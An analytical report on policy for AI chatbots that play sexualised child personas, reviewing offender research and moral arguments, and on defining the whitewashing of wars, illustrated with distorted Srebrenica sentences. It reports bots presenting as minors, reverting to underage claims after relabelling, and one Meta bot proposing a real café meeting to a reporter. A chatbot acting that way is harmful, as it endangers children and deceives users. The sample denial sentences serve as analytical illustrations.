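The figures above, including the 10,000 labelled bots, don't show whether adults commonly or rarely use a model to draft messages to children. Graphika searched public character cards, and the Internet Watch Foundation's 17 reports concern images on a website. An adult can send the drafted messages himself from an ordinary account on a game or messaging app, where the child sees no sign that a model wrote them. The AI company may hold the request and the messaging service the conversation, but neither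 has both. Police who recover the messages would still need the adult's chatbot history to learn that a model wrote them.

There is better evidence that the deception is feasible. The French streamer's AI-generated adolescent convinced a 66-year-old man, and a child would have less experience to draw on. Internet Watch Foundation analysts also found dark-web forum users discussing how mainstream chatbots had helped them set up image generators. That is a different task from impersonating a child, but it shows that some offenders are willing to use a commercial service. Graphika found bots that act out grooming, with the user as either the adult or the child. Someone could use one to rehearse, although it is impossible to tell from a character card whether anyone has.

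A bot can also mislead people even when no predator is controlling it. One Meta character tested by The Wall Street Journal described itself as a high-school pupil. It told a reporter that it came from Oakland, where he lived, and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. The reporter knew that nobody would be there, but a lonely fifteen-year-old might have believed the bot and gone.

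### What the companies changed and who checked

Botify AI removed the bots that O'Donnell had asked about. It said it had filters meant to stop people from creating underage characters of this kind, but O'Donnell reported on 3 March 2025 that others were still on the site. Removing the bots a journalist has flagged is easy, and it is little evidence that the rest of the catalogue is free of them.

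In February 2025 the Journal sent Meta transcripts of conversations with the schoolgirl character, which was still available two months later. Some other user-made bots that had claimed to be underage began calling themselves "ageless", but they sometimes claimed to be underage again during a conversation. The new label changed how the bots described themselves but left much of their personas as they were.

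Safety staff at Meta had asked the company to stop bots from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from bots capable of sexual role-play, according to the Journal's sources. The sources said Zuckerberg first resisted limits, then agreed in late 2024 to bar teenagers' accounts from user-made bots. Meta denies that he resisted. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* tested the block in April 2025 by logging in with accounts of different ages. Accounts registered to minors got an error message, while adult accounts could still use AI Studio. This is one of the few company measures that an outsider has tested and found to work, at least for children who give their real age. It does not stop adults from talking to sexualised child personas, as state attorneys general complained in a May 2025 letter to Meta, published by the South Carolina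 Attorney General (2025).

Meta's rule on child personas has become stricter, at least on paper, since April 2025, when it still allowed adults to have romantic role-play with bots that described themselves as high-school age. In its reply to the Brazilian notice, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots*, Meta said it does not allow AIs "to present as under 18" and removes those it identifies. This is close to the blanket ban in DeepSeek's developer terms.

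Enforcement is harder to judge. Brazil's notice of 15 August 2025 ordered Meta to remove the bots immediately (Digital Policy Alert, *Attorney General of the Union and Office of the Solicitor General issued*) and gave it 72 hours. According to PPC Land, the deadline passed without public confirmation that Meta had complied, and the notice carried no penalty. When Reuters reported on the celebrity bots later that month, Meta deleted several of them and admitted it had failed to enforce its policies.

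The Australian notices brought quicker changes, again mostly to who may use a service. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Chai ended free access to its companions. Nomi promised further age checks and said it was improving its detection of abuse material. During the period eSafety asked about, Nomi had only suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to produce such material, which eSafety considered inadequate. The card-sharing site withdrew from Australia, but its character cards remain available everywhere else. eSafety welcomed these moves, and they may well protect Australian children.

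Outside checks are rare partly because they are legally risky. A researcher who tests whether a bot will produce sexual material about a child may commit an offence if it does. The British government plans to let designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models, which would remove that obstacle for a few organisations. Repeating Graphika's search would be simpler, because it only involves reading public cards. It would show whether the number of openly labelled bots had fallen, but that number could also fall if creators merely deleted the labels or changed "fifteen" to "ageless".

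## Whether a sexualised child persona does harm when no child takes part

Suppose a man has sexual conversations with a chatbot that plays a twelve-year-old. He knows it is a machine, the character is invented, there are no pictures, and he tells nobody. Most people find this repugnant, but it is hard to say whom it harms. Opponents argue that it makes the man more dangerous to real children, that he helps make abuse seem acceptable, or that what he does is wrong regardless of the consequences. A few people think the chatbot might make him less dangerous.

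### The escalation argument

According to the escalation argument, repeated sexual talk with a child persona puts real children at risk because it strengthens a person's sexual interest in children or weakens the restraints on it, and either change makes the person more likely to abuse a child.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes two ways synthetic material could do harm even when no child takes part. Some compulsive users of pornography develop a tolerance and look for more extreme material. Other people have long been attracted to children but have never acted on it, out of conscience or fear of the law, and synthetic material may draw them in because it seems safe. The paper is mainly about images, but it mentions chatbots as a way to make such material more emotionally engaging.

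Some users describe escalation themselves. Soloveva's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* presents a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children of 20,592 adults who had searched for or viewed child sexual abuse material. One respondent wrote of AI-generated images, "Eventually the novelty wears off and you need to see the real thing." But the survey recruited people who were searching for abuse material on the dark web, so it was much less likely to reach anyone for whom invented children were enough.

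Research on whether users go on to approach children mostly concerns images of real abuse. *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, by Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, analysed 1,546 anonymous answers to an earlier dark-web survey. Of the respondents, 42 percent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing abuse material, and 58 percent feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts with a child or an adult. More frequent users were more likely to have sought contact. However, the analysis covers only a sixth of the 9,282 people who started the survey, partly because many dropped out or skipped questions, and it had no comparison group of similar people who had not viewed the material.

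Studies of convicted offenders have a different problem because they don't establish the order of events. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* summarises a 2011 pooled analysis by Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, in which about 12 percent of men convicted of online sexual offences already had an official record of a contact offence (one that involves physical contact with a victim). In studies that asked the men themselves, 55 percent reported one. Official records clearly miss many contact offences, but neither figure shows that the images came first.

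Following offenders after conviction avoids this problem. Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin (2026), in *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences*, report on 238 men in British Columbia whose only sexual offences involved abuse material. One of them (0.4 percent) was known to have committed a contact offence over the next four years or so, compared with four (4.3 percent) of 94 men who already had a history of contact offences. All the men were under supervision, which may have deterred some of them and would not have detected every offence. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most men who view abuse images will go on to abuse a child.

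The main objection to the escalation argument is that an existing sexual interest in children could explain both the material a man looks for and any offence he commits. SMART Office's *Internet Facilitated Sexual Offending*, a chapter from the US Justice Department, explains that psychiatrists treat the use of abuse images as evidence of paedophilic disorder. On this view, using the chatbot would be a sign of the danger rather than a cause. Defenders of the argument can reply that an existing interest can still grow, and that a chatbot offers more than a picture does because it responds. This reply is plausible but needs its own evidence.

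### What is known about invented children

Few studies separate sexual material about fictional children from material involving real ones. The most useful is a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025), based on an anonymous survey of a dark-web forum for people attracted to children. The poster compares 1,196 people who had viewed only fictional material with 1,807 who had viewed both fictional and real abuse material.

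| Self-reported behaviour | Fictional material only | Fictional and real material |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with a real child offline | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child | 38.5% | 39.0% |

The question about conversations with a fictional child listed role-play, avatars and AI as examples, so it is the part of this research most relevant to chatbots. Having such conversations did not distinguish the more dangerous group, because both groups were equally likely to report them even though one was about fifteen times as likely to report having abused a child offline.

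This does not show that the chatbots are harmless. The poster does not report whether, within each group, people who had these conversations offended more than those who didn't. It also captures respondents at only one point in time, and some of those who had viewed only fictional material may since have moved on to real material. About a fifth of that group rated their inclination towards sexual contact with a child above the lowest of five levels. Almost nobody on the forum had viewed only real material, which is equally consistent with people starting with fiction and with people who want real material taking whatever they can find.

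Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, asked 733 people attracted to children about their willingness to offend. Those who used fictional material depicting children said they were more willing, but the link disappeared once the analysis took other factors into account. People with a more permissive attitude to sex between adults and children were more willing, and people who were more sexually satisfied were less willing. This counts against the idea that fictional material directly increases willingness to offend. The material could still increase it indirectly by making people's attitudes more permissive, and an analysis that holds attitudes constant would hide that harm. Holding satisfaction constant would also hide a benefit if the material made people more satisfied.

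No study seems to have followed users of sexualised child personas over time or surveyed them as a separate group. CyberScoop nevertheless reports that academic research shows virtual abuse material can lead to escalation, because talking to a chatbot that poses as a minor can feel so much like talking to a real minor. That resemblance is a good reason to worry, perhaps more about chatbots than about drawings. But the evidence on pictures is mixed, and nobody has shown that it applies to chatbots.

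### The substitution argument

The opposite argument is that a sexualised persona of an invented child could protect real children. It assumes that the persona would give some satisfaction to people who are attracted to children and cannot lawfully satisfy that attraction, and that this would make them less likely to use real abuse material or approach a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument, and trace a careful version of it to the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri, who wrote in 2018, before today's image generators and chatbots.

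People who argue that such material can prevent abuse by serving as a substitute often cite a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Diamond and colleagues, which linked wider access to pornography, including pornography depicting children, to lower rates of sex crime. The pornography became available when Communist rule ended, and so much else changed at the same time that the study can't isolate its effect. It also can't show whether the people who used the material would otherwise have offended.

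Sex dolls that look like children offer a closer comparison, because the user knows that the "child" is an object. Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, surveyed 85 men who owned one and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll. The survey asked the men to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to commit the abuse described in imaginary situations. Owners averaged 1.42 and non-owners 2.05. However, only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered these questions, and the owners knew that legislatures were debating bans on their dolls, which gave them a reason to look harmless. About 20 percent of the owners who answered and 16 percent of the non-owners said they had had sexual contact with someone under 16 since turning 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

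Harper and Lievesley concluded that their results gave no specific evidence that dolls protect or endanger children. A year later Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, called the same results "supportive of a potentially cathartic effect". The earlier, more cautious reading is better, because men who are less inclined to offend may be more likely to buy a doll, and only one owner in the sample mentioned preventing offences as a purpose of his doll.

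A further objection is that such an outlet would lack the controls used in harm reduction for drug users, which usually means a measured dose under supervision. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that synthetic abuse material comes with neither, and that people use it in private, often near online communities that encourage them to go further. They accept that some carefully controlled material might help certain people to live without offending, provided it neither depicts real children nor is built from images of them, but they want strict evidence first.

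Escalation and substitution could both occur, in different people. In Seto's motivation-facilitation model, which many of these researchers use, a motive such as sexual interest in children usually leads to an offence only when something else makes offending easier, such as alcohol, an antisocial personality or time alone with a child. A chatbot might be enough to satisfy a cautious user but make a reckless one more likely to offend. The total effect on children would depend on how many users there are of each kind, which is unknown.

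So the dispute is partly about who has to prove what. Harper and Lievesley criticise a report for the Australian Institute of Criminology that found no evidence either way on dolls but still called it "reasonable to assume" that they could increase abuse. They are right that the report treated two untested ideas unequally. A precautionary ban also carries a risk, because it would leave some children less protected if substitution works. But a company that sells sexualised child personas as a safe outlet is making a claim about public health, and a survey of 79 people who chose to take part is not enough to support that claim, just as it would not be enough to approve a medicine.

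### The normalisation argument

The man in the example tells nobody, but other users belong to communities like those Graphika studied, where creators of harmful bots compete with one another. According to the normalisation argument, approval from such a community changes what its members regard as acceptable. Someone who would once have been ashamed of a sexualised child persona learns that others admire it, then comes to believe that "no one is harmed", and may eventually excuse the abuse of real children too.

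There is more evidence linking harmful behaviour to contact with other users of abuse material than there is for escalation through fiction alone. Insoll and colleagues found that respondents in contact with other users were more likely to have sought contact with children. In Samithamby and colleagues' survey, people who had viewed real as well as fictional material held attitudes more supportive of offending and were more likely to know someone who possessed real material. Both differences remained after the analysis adjusted for the other risk factors measured.

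Someone who already thinks sex with children is harmless will look for a forum that agrees, so the forum may not change his beliefs. Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending. Groups can also discourage their members, and some people on the Reddit forums in Graphika's study objected to sexualised child personas.

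Even so, a forum that only attracts such people can still put them in touch with someone who has real abuse material. The argument is therefore stronger against public catalogues and sharing sites than against private use. To cover a man who keeps his chatbot to himself, it has to be about society as a whole. The legal scholar Bela Chatterjee makes such an argument about dolls, writing that permitting the trade could be seen as sanctioning "the portrayal of children as sexual objects". That is a reason not to sell or advertise such bots, but it is a much weaker objection to a bot nobody else knows about.

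### The moral argument and the gamer's dilemma

Many people would still condemn the man if they knew for certain that he would never hurt anyone. They think it is wrong to seek out and cultivate pleasure in the imagined abuse of a child, because such abuse is something one ought to abhor. The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar argument about child-like dolls and robots, drawing on Litska Strikwerda's work. *Sex Doll Ownership* calls this argument legal moralism, the view that the immorality of an act can be a reason to ban it even if it harms nobody else.

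One objection is that nobody chooses whom they are attracted to, and a fantasy is not a deed. If a man does no wrong when such a thought crosses his mind, it seems odd that he does wrong by typing it to a machine. But having a thought is different from building on it. Lievesley and colleagues, who are not making a moral argument, describe research that separates fleeting sexual thoughts from deliberate fantasising, in which a person constructs and rehearses a scene. A long conversation with a chatbot is plainly deliberate. The critic may answer that even deliberate fantasy in a man's head is his own business, and the two sides often simply disagree about that.

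The harder objection comes from video games. The philosopher Morgan Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, noticed that millions of people commit murder in games and think nothing of it, because nobody really dies. Yet nobody is really hurt by virtual child abuse either, and most people think it is wrong. The dilemma consists of three claims that can't all be true:

- Virtual murder is permissible.
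- Virtual child abuse is not permissible.
- There is no morally relevant difference between them.

Luck considered several possible moral differences between virtual murder and virtual child abuse and rejected them all. One was that virtual child abuse singles out a vulnerable group. But some games also let players kill children, and people who accept that can't object merely because the victims are children. Another was that anyone who enjoys virtual child abuse must enjoy the idea of real abuse, while people play violent games for the competition or the story. This fits most players, but it makes wrongness depend on the player's motive. Committing virtual child abuse only to win the game would then be acceptable, and relishing each virtual murder would be wrong.

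Christopher Bartel proposed a different solution, that virtual child abuse, unlike virtual murder, is a form of child pornography. *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a commentary published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, sets out his view. However, a game could include the abuse without showing it, and most people would still object to a player who chose to commit it. This weakness matters less for chatbots, since a sexualised child persona exists for sexual conversation. Bartel's solution also needs to explain why child pornography is wrong when it involves no child, which is close to the question it was meant to answer.

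Ali (2015) argues in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* that virtual murder and virtual child abuse should both be judged in context. Some virtual murders are wrong and some depictions of child abuse are not, for instance in a serious story about a victim. This is sensible, and it also separates a novelist's difficult scene from a bot made for arousal. But it doesn't resolve the dilemma when two games provide equally little context. If one rewards the player for killing strangers and the other for abusing children, most people will still think the second is worse.

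*How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020) bases its solution on how a simulation feels to the user. Murder in most games never feels like killing anyone, whereas simulations of child abuse are usually designed as erotica and so aim at an experience close to the real one. This reasoning applies strongly to chatbots, because a typed conversation with an invented child can be almost identical, for the user, to one with a real child, while no game comes that close to real murder. However, the solution seems to excuse simulations too crude to convince anybody, which many people would also condemn.

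Other philosophers question whether the starting intuitions are sound. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, whether or not it affects the player's character or behaviour. Ordinary opinion may be closer to this view than Luck assumed. The philosopher Michael Hemmingsen cites a 2023 survey by Paul Formosa and colleagues in which respondents judged both virtual acts morally unacceptable. Montefiore and Formosa, by contrast, suggest that the intuitions left over after the easy cases may not be moral ones. Disgust, for example, can be mistaken for a moral judgement.

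None of these solutions has won general agreement. The dilemma shows that anyone who defends violent games only on the ground that nobody was hurt must accept the same defence of these bots. It does not show that sexual talk with an invented child is acceptable, because a person can also resolve the dilemma by condemning virtual murder.

### Fictional violence in war

Luck's dilemma may not apply to an ordinary war game, because killing an enemy soldier in battle is not usually murder, but it does apply to a game in which the player shoots prisoners or burns a village. If virtual murder is permissible because it has no victim, so is a virtual massacre. Bartel's solution gives no reason to object to the massacre, because it is not pornography. Ali's solution would distinguish a game that makes the player face what he has done from one that presents the killing as something to enjoy. Anyone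 who thinks it wrong to simulate murder must object to both games.

All of this applies to invented wars. But a chatbot that defends a real massacre makes a claim about people who died, and their families may read it, so the chatbot's author can't say that there was no victim.

### Non-sexual personas and real children

These arguments give little reason to object to non-sexual child personas. A trainee interviewer who questions a simulated six-year-old is not feeding a sexual interest, joining a group that approves of abuse or taking pleasure in abuse. Objections to a chatbot that poses as a lonely teenager's friend concern deception, and would apply equally if it posed as a kindly adult.

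The escalation argument might also apply to a non-sexual child persona. The doll owners in Harper and Lievesley's survey used their dolls for emotional reasons about as much as for sexual ones, with average ratings of 6.1 and 6.7 out of 10. A person attracted to children might likewise want an innocent-seeming child persona for company. That could ease his loneliness, or it could teach him how to befriend a child. The survey doesn't show which effect is more likely, and a rule against sexual content would not cover such a persona.

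When a sexualised persona uses a real child's likeness, the child, or the adult that child has become, can suffer humiliation and lose control over how others see them. This harm does not depend on whether the user goes on to commit further abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe offenders who make new synthetic images of children already known from past abuse, which continues the abuse in a new form after the children are safe. The argument does not extend to invented characters, because it requires an identifiable child.

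Pictures of an invented child can still depend on real victims. In 2023 a researcher found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. If a bot's pictures come from such a model, images of real children contributed to them, even if nobody could recognise those children. For a bot that only writes, the same objection would depend on the text used to train its model.

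## What counts as whitewashing an act of war

Rules against whitewashing concern real wars. Anyone applying such a rule has to know whether a state was wrong to start the war, what its forces did while fighting, and how a description can hide either.

### What an act of aggression is

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. States took almost thirty more years to agree on a definition of aggression. An expert who studied the question for the UN in 1951 thought a definition was impossible, and three special committees failed to produce one before a fourth succeeded, as Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*.

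The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), annexed to Resolution 3314, defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territory or political independence of another state, or in any other way that breaches the UN Charter. With or without a declaration of war, acts of aggression include invasion, bombardment, blockade, annexation by force, sending armed bands across a border, and letting another state use one's territory for an attack.

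The state that first uses force in breach of the UN Charter is presumed to be the aggressor, although the Security Council may decide otherwise, for instance because the incident was too minor. No political, economic or military reason can justify aggression, but the definition leaves the Charter's exceptions intact. A government defending its war therefore usually argues that it acted in self-defence and so committed no aggression, rather than that its aggression was justified.

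The 1974 definition concerns states. The ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010) added a crime for individuals to the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. It uses the 1974 list of acts but applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, and none of these is enough by itself. So a brief border raid could be an act of aggression by a state without making its president a criminal, and a conscript who marches in an invasion does not commit this crime. In a rule about whitewashing, "aggression" normally has the wider meaning, the wrong done by the state.

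### Starting a war and fighting it

Lawyers separate the question of who may go to war from the question of how armies must fight. The rules on fighting protect civilians and prisoners on both sides, whoever started the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) gives a practical reason for this. If a country's cause decided which rules applied to it, "every party would claim to be a victim of aggression".

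An army can invade a neighbour illegally without massacring anyone, and soldiers defending their own country can still commit a war crime by shooting prisoners. A writer can whitewash either wrong, and AIR 2024's wording, "war or aggression", covers both, a clear advantage over DeepSeek's narrower clause. Aggression requires two states, so a rule limited to aggression would not cover a government that slaughters its own citizens, as Rwanda's did in 1994.

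### The forms of whitewashing

Whitewashing a war or an atrocity means describing it so that its wrongs, victims or perpetrators are left out or look acceptable. AIR 2024 lists atrocity denial separately, but denial is the most direct form of whitewashing.

In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, they accept that something happened but give it another meaning, as when officials call a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their usual meaning but reject the moral consequences.

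Cohen's scheme covers many forms of whitewashing, but a rule for written text needs finer distinctions. Minimising an atrocity means admitting it happened but presenting it as much smaller than the evidence supports. Euphemism replaces a plain word with a vague or technical one. A writer can also phrase sentences to hide who acted, or leave out the victims. Justification presents the act as necessary or deserved, and glorification presents it as admirable. False balance presents a documented fact and its denial as if the evidence for each were comparable.

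People can whitewash an act of war without planning to deceive anyone. Orwell (1946) wrote in *Politics and the English Language* that when soldiers bomb villages and drive out the inhabitants, "this is called pacification". He thought that writers who use ready-made phrases partly conceal their meaning even from themselves.

### One event described nine ways

On 11 July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces under General Ratko Mladić captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN Security Council had declared a "safe area" in 1993. They forced out around 30,000 women, children and elderly people, and detained and executed the men and boys at several sites. They later dug up many of the bodies and reburied them elsewhere to hide the crime. This account comes from *About the 1995 Genocide in Srebrenica* by the IRMCT, the successor to the UN tribunal that tried the perpetrators. That tribunal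 and the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the killings were genocide.

An accurate sentence would be "In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and executed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys." Each sentence in the table distorts it in one of the eight ways.

| Form | Distorted sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
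| Denial | "There was no massacre at Srebrenica." | It is false. |
| Minimising | "A few hundred men died near Srebrenica, mostly in combat." | The number and the manner of death are false. |
| Euphemism | "Bosnian Serb forces secured Srebrenica and dealt with its men of military age." | "Dealt with" stands for "executed", and the boys have become men. |
| Hidden actor | "More than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys lost their lives at Srebrenica." | It is true, but nobody kills them. |
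| Omitted victims | "In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica." | It is true, but the killings are missing. |
| Justification | "Bosnian Serb forces had to execute the men, who would otherwise have fought again." | It admits the killings but treats murder as a military necessity. |
| Glorification | "The heroes who took Srebrenica deserve their nation's thanks." | It praises the perpetrators. |
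| False balance | "Some say that Bosnian Serb forces executed thousands of men; others say the men died in battle." | People do say both, but courts have established the executions. |

Fact-checking would immediately catch denial and minimising. It would miss sentences that hide who acted, omit the victims or present a false balance, because they contain nothing untrue. The other forms of whitewashing depend on word choice or moral judgement.

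Whitewashing also can't be judged from a single sentence. The IRMCT writes on its own page that up to 8,000 men and boys "were killed or went missing" without saying who killed them, but it names the Bosnian Serb forces in the sentence before. Leaving out who acted matters when the information is missing from the whole text. A fair test is whether a reader who knew nothing else would come away with a false idea of what happened, who did it and to whom, or would mistake a serious wrong for an acceptable act.

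Honest accounts can differ over numbers. The Srebrenica Memorial Center counts 8,372 victims, while the tribunal has used both "more than 7,000" and "up to 8,000". The UN's *About the 1995 Genocide in Srebrenica* puts the number of people convicted at 16, and the IRMCT puts it at 18. These differences do not excuse minimising, which means giving numbers far below what the evidence allows.

The accurate sentence does not use the word "genocide", and some survivors might call that a softening too. But a person can accept the facts and still dispute the legal label. At the trial of General Radislav Krstić, the defence accepted that Serb forces had killed thousands of Muslim men because of the group they belonged to, but argued that this did not meet the definition of genocide, IWPR reported. The judges rejected that argument. A law student who sets out all the killings and argues that the judges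 misread the definition is wrong according to two courts, but she has not hidden any of the facts. A politician who rejects the label to make listeners think little happened is whitewashing.

In practice, the forms usually appear together. Officials in Serbia and in Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia, have called the genocide a "fabricated myth", questioned the number of victims and celebrated the crimes, according to Just Security, an American website on law and policy. The Youth Initiative for Human Rights' *Authorities in Serbia denied war crimes from the 1990s* records at least 50 cases of denial by the Serbian authorities in 2025 and at least 60 in which they glorified convicted war criminals. Denying a crime is inconsistent with honouring a man for committing it, but both serve the same purpose. Cohen encountered the same combination in Israel after he helped to document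 the torture of Palestinian detainees. The official and mainstream response was that it didn't happen, the investigators were biased, it wasn't really torture, and it was justified anyway.

The same forms can whitewash the start of a war. Changing "Germany invaded Poland in September 1939" to "War broke out in Poland in September 1939" removes the actor, and even careful historians write the second version without noticing the omission. Russia's government used a euphemism when it called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation".

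### Hard cases

Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because the United States had cut off their oil. Saying so explains the attack, and readers need that fact to understand the war. Adding that the embargo "left Japan no choice" turns the explanation into a justification. Since a single clause can make this difference, a filter that blocks text by topic will also block a good deal of ordinary history.

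**A debate speech for one side.** A student told to defend the invasion of Poland will leave out the Polish dead and dwell on German grievances. The audience knows she was assigned her side and also hears an opponent's reply, so it gets a fair picture overall. The assignment justifies selective argument but not invented facts, such as a claim that Poland attacked first.

When a soldier narrating a novel says that his platoon "cleaned out" a village, the novelist may have chosen the euphemism deliberately. If the novel also shows the burnt houses and a neighbour who will not speak to him, readers will judge him for the phrase. Another novelist might share the soldier's view and use the same phrase to whitewash the massacre. Telling the two apart usually requires the whole book, which a chatbot asked for one page does not have.

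**Translating propaganda for analysts** is the easiest case to judge. It isn't whitewashing, because the translator makes no claim of her own and analysts need the original euphemisms and boasts intact. A translator who turned "liberation" into "invasion" would mislead them.

Philosophers who think some wars are permissible usually judge them by six criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists as just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. Proportionality means weighing the good a war achieves against the harm it does, so a serious just-war argument has to account for the people killed. Such an argument is close to the opposite of whitewashing, even when its conclusion is mistaken. An essay that praises the cause and never mentions the casualties skips the hardest part of the argument and might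 well be whitewashing.

Many German villages have a memorial stone with the names of local men who died between 1939 and 1945. It leaves out the people those men fought and who started the war, but few visitors expect a list of names to be a history. An inscription saying "They died defending their homeland" would be different because it makes a claim, and that claim is false for a man killed in the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. A memorial that honours someone as a hero for acts a court has found to be crimes plainly glorifies those acts.

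When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they argued that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the invasion. Many governments and most international lawyers disagreed, and no international court has ruled on its legality. A text that sets out both positions and says which has more support does not create false balance. But other facts about the war are settled. For example, American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and courts martial convicted several of them.

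### The censorship objection

Someone enforcing a rule against whitewashing aggression must decide which wars were acts of aggression, and whoever decides can use the rule to silence people. This objection is serious because no neutral body reliably makes that decision.

The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for determining whether a state has committed aggression. The 1974 definition of aggression allows the Council to find that a listed act is not aggression, or that an unlisted one is. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution against themselves or their allies. Wilmshurst found in 2008 that the definition had almost never served its main purpose of guiding the Council.

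The International Criminal Court does little to fill the gap. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the court can't try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression. This protects the leaders of the United States, Russia and China. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) records that only 49 of the 125 member states had ratified the aggression amendments and that the court had never investigated the crime. Five states proposed wider jurisdiction. GIPA, an institute that campaigned for the change, reports in *Outcome of the Special Session* that France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan blocked progress, and that member states postponed the proposal until 2029. The opponents said the existing limits reflect a balance struck in 2010. They may mean it, but the limits also make a court less likely to judge their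 own wars.

That leaves the decision to companies and the governments that regulate them, and a company could enforce a neutrally worded clause selectively. A Chinese company could apply a clause like DeepSeek's to Japan's invasion of China in 1937 but not to China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, which Beijing calls a "self-defensive counterattack". An American company with an identical clause might block a defence of Russia's war in Ukraine but allow a defence of the invasion of Iraq.

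A denial can also be true. Cohen begins his account of denial with this possibility, since governments are sometimes falsely accused and may deny the accusation in good faith. A wartime rule against denying atrocities would have punished people who correctly denied the 1917 reports in British newspapers that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat. The British government admitted in 1925 that the story was false.

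### What courts, votes and archives can settle

The reply is that many cases no longer depend on political opinion. A rule could require only that texts not contradict well-established findings, which would give a censor much less discretion.

Court findings are often the firmest, because the accused has every reason to attack the evidence. Krstić's lawyers did not dispute the killings, even though he faced a long prison sentence. The ICTY, the tribunal that tried him, called the murder of thousands of Srebrenica's Muslims "undisputed". Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who took part in the executions, and Momir Nikolić, an officer who had coordinated the reburials, both pleaded guilty. Readers can accept this evidence without trusting a government or a newspaper.

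Courts have less often ruled on who started a war. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, which for most purposes settles who started the war with Poland. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua, and that Uganda had done the same to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court did not call Uganda's conduct aggression, so a text that does goes further than the ruling.

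Votes in the UN General Assembly are weaker evidence, because governments vote partly with their allies, trade and own pasts in mind. In March 2022 the Assembly deplored Russia's "aggression" against Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. In 2024 it condemned denial of the Srebrenica genocide by only 84 votes to 19, with 68 abstentions, although years of trials had tested the evidence on Srebrenica far more thoroughly. A lopsided vote is still useful when the main facts are public, as they were when Russia invaded Ukraine.

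Archives can settle a case that never reached an international court. Cohen notes that official records, survivors, other witnesses and historians thoroughly documented the deaths of well over a million Armenians between 1915 and 1917, and that Turkish governments nevertheless denied responsibility for eighty years. Physical evidence also matters. According to *The United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Srebrenica*, the reburials at Srebrenica helped deniers by making bodies hard to identify, but advances in identifying remains have since made denial harder.

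An official-looking report is not enough, though. According to *30 years after*, a commission sponsored by the Bosnian Serb authorities produced a report that contradicted the courts on Srebrenica, and the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik sent it to Russia, China and right-wing members of the European Parliament. The report looked like an independent inquiry, but it lacked the hostile party, with access to the evidence and a chance to reply, that makes a trial persuasive.

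JURIST's *Genocide denial is often a state project* presents the work of Iva Vukušić, who argues that evidence can limit denial without ending it. The Srebrenica Memorial Center's latest report counts 149 cases of denial, up from 99 in the previous period, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Memorijalni centar Srebrenica* (2026). These totals vary widely, from 234 in 2021 to 693 a year later, so they are better evidence that denial persists than of any trend.

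The reply works well for atrocities that courts or historians have examined. It works less well for the start of wars, where there are fewer rulings. It also doesn't answer the worry about selective enforcement, since a company still chooses which findings to enforce. A rule like Mistral's, which covers only denial, leaves the company less discretion than DeepSeek's does, but it doesn't cover justification or glorification.

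### Cases that remain unsettled

Disagreement over what counts as whitewashing is clearest for wars fought to stop atrocities without the Security Council's approval. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to halt the violence in Kosovo, and an independent international commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. A writer can defend the campaign morally while accepting that it broke the law. Someone who thinks only the law counts will say the writer is justifying an illegal war, and facts can't resolve that disagreement.

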